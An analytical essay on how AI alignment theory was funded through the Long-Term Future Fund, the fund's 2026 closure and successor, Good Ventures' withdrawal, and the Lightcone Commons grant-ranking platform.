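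Open Philanthropy's pro rata share of this would be small. If the fund spent its oldest money first, the match money paid for about $60,000 of narrow theory before running out around November 2024, and other donors funded any theory grants after that.

Some signs suggest that the fund became a less convenient source of money for theorists. The Long-Term Future Fund (2024) announced a grant round for early 2025 and promised decisions within a month and a half of the deadline, which one reader welcomed. But in February 2025 another reader quoted a notice on the application page saying that the LTFF and the EAIF could not make grants ending after 31 August that year, so a new grant had to last less than seven months. Wentworth's latest grant had been for one year. Vanessa Kosoy's had covered two years, so it would have been running out at about this time.

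The notice probably had to do with which organization legally housed the funds. EA Funds was preparing to leave Effective Ventures in 2024, and by 2026 the LTFF was making its grants within the Centre for Effective Altruism. Caleb Parikh, who still led the LTFF, later wrote that many of the grants he was most excited about, including those to individuals and for-profit companies, were legally awkward for the Centre, and that over time he had let this affect what he was willing to consider. Most of the theorists on the narrow lists were individuals. If the fund's support for theory did decline, its parent charity's caution explains the decline at least as well as the loss of Open Philanthropy's money.

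The Long-Term Future Fund's later list of nine borderline proposals also suggests that the fund would not have spent a little more money on theory. The proposals total $566,000. Four technical AI projects account for $306,000 of this, including work on detecting deception in language models and on replacing parts of a network with readable programs. Two biosecurity projects account for another $145,000. The managers had put nearly all their money into alignment when they were short of it in 2023, so the inclusion of biosecurity projects suggests that money was less tight when they made the list.

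### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

A few months after the match expired, Good Ventures stopped funding several causes it had supported through Open Philanthropy. Besides alignment research, the LTFF was open to funding community building among effective altruists and rationalists, and voting reform in the United States. If Good Ventures wanted none of its money to reach certain causes, it might have had to avoid general funds that supported them. Open Philanthropy could then have been unable to renew its grants to the LTFF, whatever it thought of theory.

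There is only indirect evidence on whether the withdrawal covered money passed through intermediaries. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the LessWrong forum, is the clearest case of a grantee that lost support. Its head, Oliver Habryka, wrote in a late 2024 fundraising appeal, *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, that changes in funding had made it more dependent on a broad community of donors than in any previous year. Lightcone has also said that many of its former institutional funders had stopped or greatly reduced their support because of political or institutional constraints, not because they had come to think it poor value.

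Lightcone did not name Good Ventures in that statement, and it was asking for money, so it had reason to describe the cuts in the way that favored it most. Part of the change also came before 2024. Open Philanthropy recommended $2.96 million over two years, according to its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023*, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything except LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. All of this concerns direct grants.

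Two decisions after the withdrawal make a general ban on funding intermediaries unlikely. In January 2025, Open Philanthropy was willing to pay EA Funds' running costs, although EA Funds still supported a wide range of projects. Its 2026 grant to Resolution also included a small budget to pass on to other alignment researchers. But the first decision was about salaries and Resolution works only on alignment, so it remains unclear whether Open Philanthropy could still have given the LTFF money to spend as it liked.

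A restriction of this kind would weaken the test without supporting abstention, because alignment theory does not appear to have been one of the abandoned causes. After the withdrawal, Open Philanthropy made its grant to Timaeus and published its request for technical proposals, which included theoretical subjects. However, it did not clearly replace the LTFF's support for agent foundations, which the request allowed only under a high bar. Its direct grants after 2023 therefore support abstention least of all, but they only partly match what a funder would do if it had just lost its coverage of the theory the LTFF supported.

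### Why the managers closed the fund

The LTFF's managers started the closure by deciding to step back, though EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* describes it as EA Funds' choice. Speaking for himself, Parikh gave several reasons, including that by 2026 other funders had large programmes for technical research, policy, field-building and people changing careers. Donors were also asking how to spend billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. EA Funds cited Nan Ransohoff's estimate that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended charitable giving.

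Parikh doubted that evaluation time was the main bottleneck, even with so much new money to distribute, though he agreed that people worried about a shortage of experienced grant-makers. He thought the field more urgently needed people who notice and act on important things that others underrate, and that full-time grant-making did little to develop that ability. The LTFF had relied on part-time managers to avoid this problem, but its many small grants needed steady attention, and the managers had come to think their other work was more useful.

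This distinction resembles the one between reach and judgement in Claire Zabel's account of why Open Philanthropy backed the fund. The new programmes could process many applications, so they could replace the fund's reach more easily than the judgement of particular people. If Open Philanthropy had mainly paid for reach, it needed the LTFF less as other programmes grew, and its failure to return fits well with its support for theory having been incidental.

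Parikh did not give a lack of money as a reason for closing the fund, and the fund's balance supports his account. When it closed, it had enough money for roughly another year at about $3 million a year. In July 2023, its reserve would have lasted only about two months at the average rate it spent over the following months. The end of Open Philanthropy's regular grants therefore did not force the closure, at least not directly.

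The managers decided against handing the fund and its name to new staff because they thought its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and that a new team should earn its own reputation. The grants to theorists did depend on personal judgement. Habryka had backed Kosoy on the word of referees he trusted, and Alexander Turner despite disagreeing with much of his research. A new manager with the same written remit might have rejected both.

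### The successor fund

The Transformative AI Fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grant-making at the Astralis Foundation. Parikh advises it. It focuses on technical AI safety and AI governance, and covers biosecurity and nuclear risk only where they involve AI. It expects most grants to be below $150,000 and few to exceed $300,000. All but three of the LTFF's narrow theory grants between 2022 and spring 2024 were also below $150,000, so grant size would not exclude theorists.

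The fund's priorities may suit individual theorists less well. EA Funds argues that the field has plenty of ways to find and train people but too few organisations for them to join, and that a first grant of $25,000 can determine whether someone tries to start one. The fund accepts applications from individuals, but it was not designed mainly for mathematicians who want a stipend to prove theorems alone. Lundin's team promised a first quarterly report before the end of 2026, which should show how the fund applies these priorities.

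The launch announcement does not list Coefficient Giving as a funder, and the only money the new fund reported was the seed grant from the LTFF's balance. If Open Philanthropy had seen the LTFF as its way of funding theory, the launch would have been a natural time for Coefficient Giving to renew that arrangement. The lack of a reported contribution is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy had not delegated theory funding to the LTFF, because the new fund was still raising money and had no record of theory grants to judge.

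### How Lightcone Commons works

Most of the LTFF's remaining money went to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka launched in 2026. The platform uses a method that its developers first built for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a related programme. This method has been used to distribute more than $100 million.

Evaluators read applications and rank them in the order they would fund them if they were the only funder. The ranking can include amounts, so an evaluator might give the first $60,000 to a theorist, then fund a laboratory until another dollar there would do no more good than a dollar for the next project. Funders can rank projects the same way, and they can also rank evaluators. A funder might follow one evaluator's ranking for the first $2 million, then divide the rest between that ranking and another evaluator's.

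When several funders want to fund the same project, they share its cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one funder has $10 million and another has $5 million, and each follows a single evaluator. The first funder's evaluator would give a theorist $90,000, and the second funder's would give $60,000. The two funders split the first $60,000 two to one, so they pay $40,000 and $20,000. The first funder pays the remaining $30,000 alone.

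This is pro rata accounting applied to each grant separately. At the LTFF, every donor who gave without restrictions helped pay for every theorist. On Lightcone Commons, a funder pays for a theorist only if it ranks the project high enough itself or follows an evaluator who does. Nobody can veto a project that others want to fund. Money is still fungible, though. If the second funder refused to support the theorist, the first would pay the whole $90,000 and have $20,000 less for other projects.

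The platform also lets funders delegate much more clearly than the LTFF did. Evaluators do not have to cover every subject, and Habryka encourages them to keep to what they know. A foundation that could not judge mathematical research could give $500,000 to an evaluator who ranked nothing else. That choice would make it obvious that the foundation was paying to have theory covered. A foundation that chose the same evaluator because it trusted her general judgment would be in much the same position as the LTFF's donors.

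Those confirmed for the first round included Parikh and Habryka, so part of the LTFF's judgement carried over. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI were also confirmed. With the applicants' agreement, almost all the LTFF's pending applications moved to the platform, and Lightcone waived its usual 5% in fees on the LTFF's contribution.

At least one specialist funder, the new Corrigibility Research Fund, planned to make very small grants through Lightcone Commons for corrigibility projects, which are close to theory. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) also announced $48,000 in prizes from the fund, on top of $27,000 in July. One prize of $14,000 went to Rubi Hudson for a way to construct goals that leave an AI system willing to accept later changes to them. Harms deliberately chose lesser-known people over well-known contributors such as Wentworth. These sums are much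 smaller than the LTFF's, but they fit the older pattern of small funders seeking out theory.

### Dustin Moskovitz's part in the first round

Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. The list of funders at launch was tentative because any of them could still withdraw.

| Funder | Expected amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if others gave $10 million |
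| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5 million |
| Two anonymous donors | At least $3 million and at least $2 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $2 million |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which Parikh directs | About $2 million |
| Two other individuals | About $300,000 together |

Moskovitz's $5 million was about a fifth of the expected total, but without it the round could have lost $15 million. The listed amounts from donors other than Tallinn would have fallen to $9.3 million, just short of the condition Tallinn had set for his own contribution. The anonymous donors might have made up the difference, or Tallinn might have relaxed the condition.

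Moskovitz took part under his own name. Lightcone Commons listed other institutions as funders, but not Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures. Habryka referred applicants to an essay by Moskovitz for his current views on giving, and mentioned Coefficient Giving only as an organisation that had helped Moskovitz give away more than a billion dollars. The $5 million is therefore not evidence that Coefficient Giving's staff had changed their minds about theory or about paying others to find grants.

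Coefficient Giving and Moskovitz's giving through Lightcone's platform are not financially independent, since his fortune is behind both. One commenter thought it would be very odd for a Coefficient Giving grant to count as matching money for a gift Moskovitz made through the platform. But their decisions can differ. Open Philanthropy gave Lightcone an exit grant for much of its work in 2023, and three years later Moskovitz planned to distribute millions through Lightcone's software. The platform's standard 3% fee on $5 million would be $150,000, so he was mainly using Lightcone to reach other grantees.

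By mid-November 2026 the first round was over. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* announced that the grants were decided and pointed readers to a report on what they had funded. A theory grant among them counts as Moskovitz's only if he ranked it himself or followed an evaluator who listed it, and only if his money reached that far down the ranking. Calling it delegation of theory would also require evidence that he chose the evaluator partly for that subject. His decision to join a platform with such varied evaluators fits a general wish for outside judgement, so any theory he paid for is more naturally read as incidental support. He planned to give $10 million over the first year if the first round went well.
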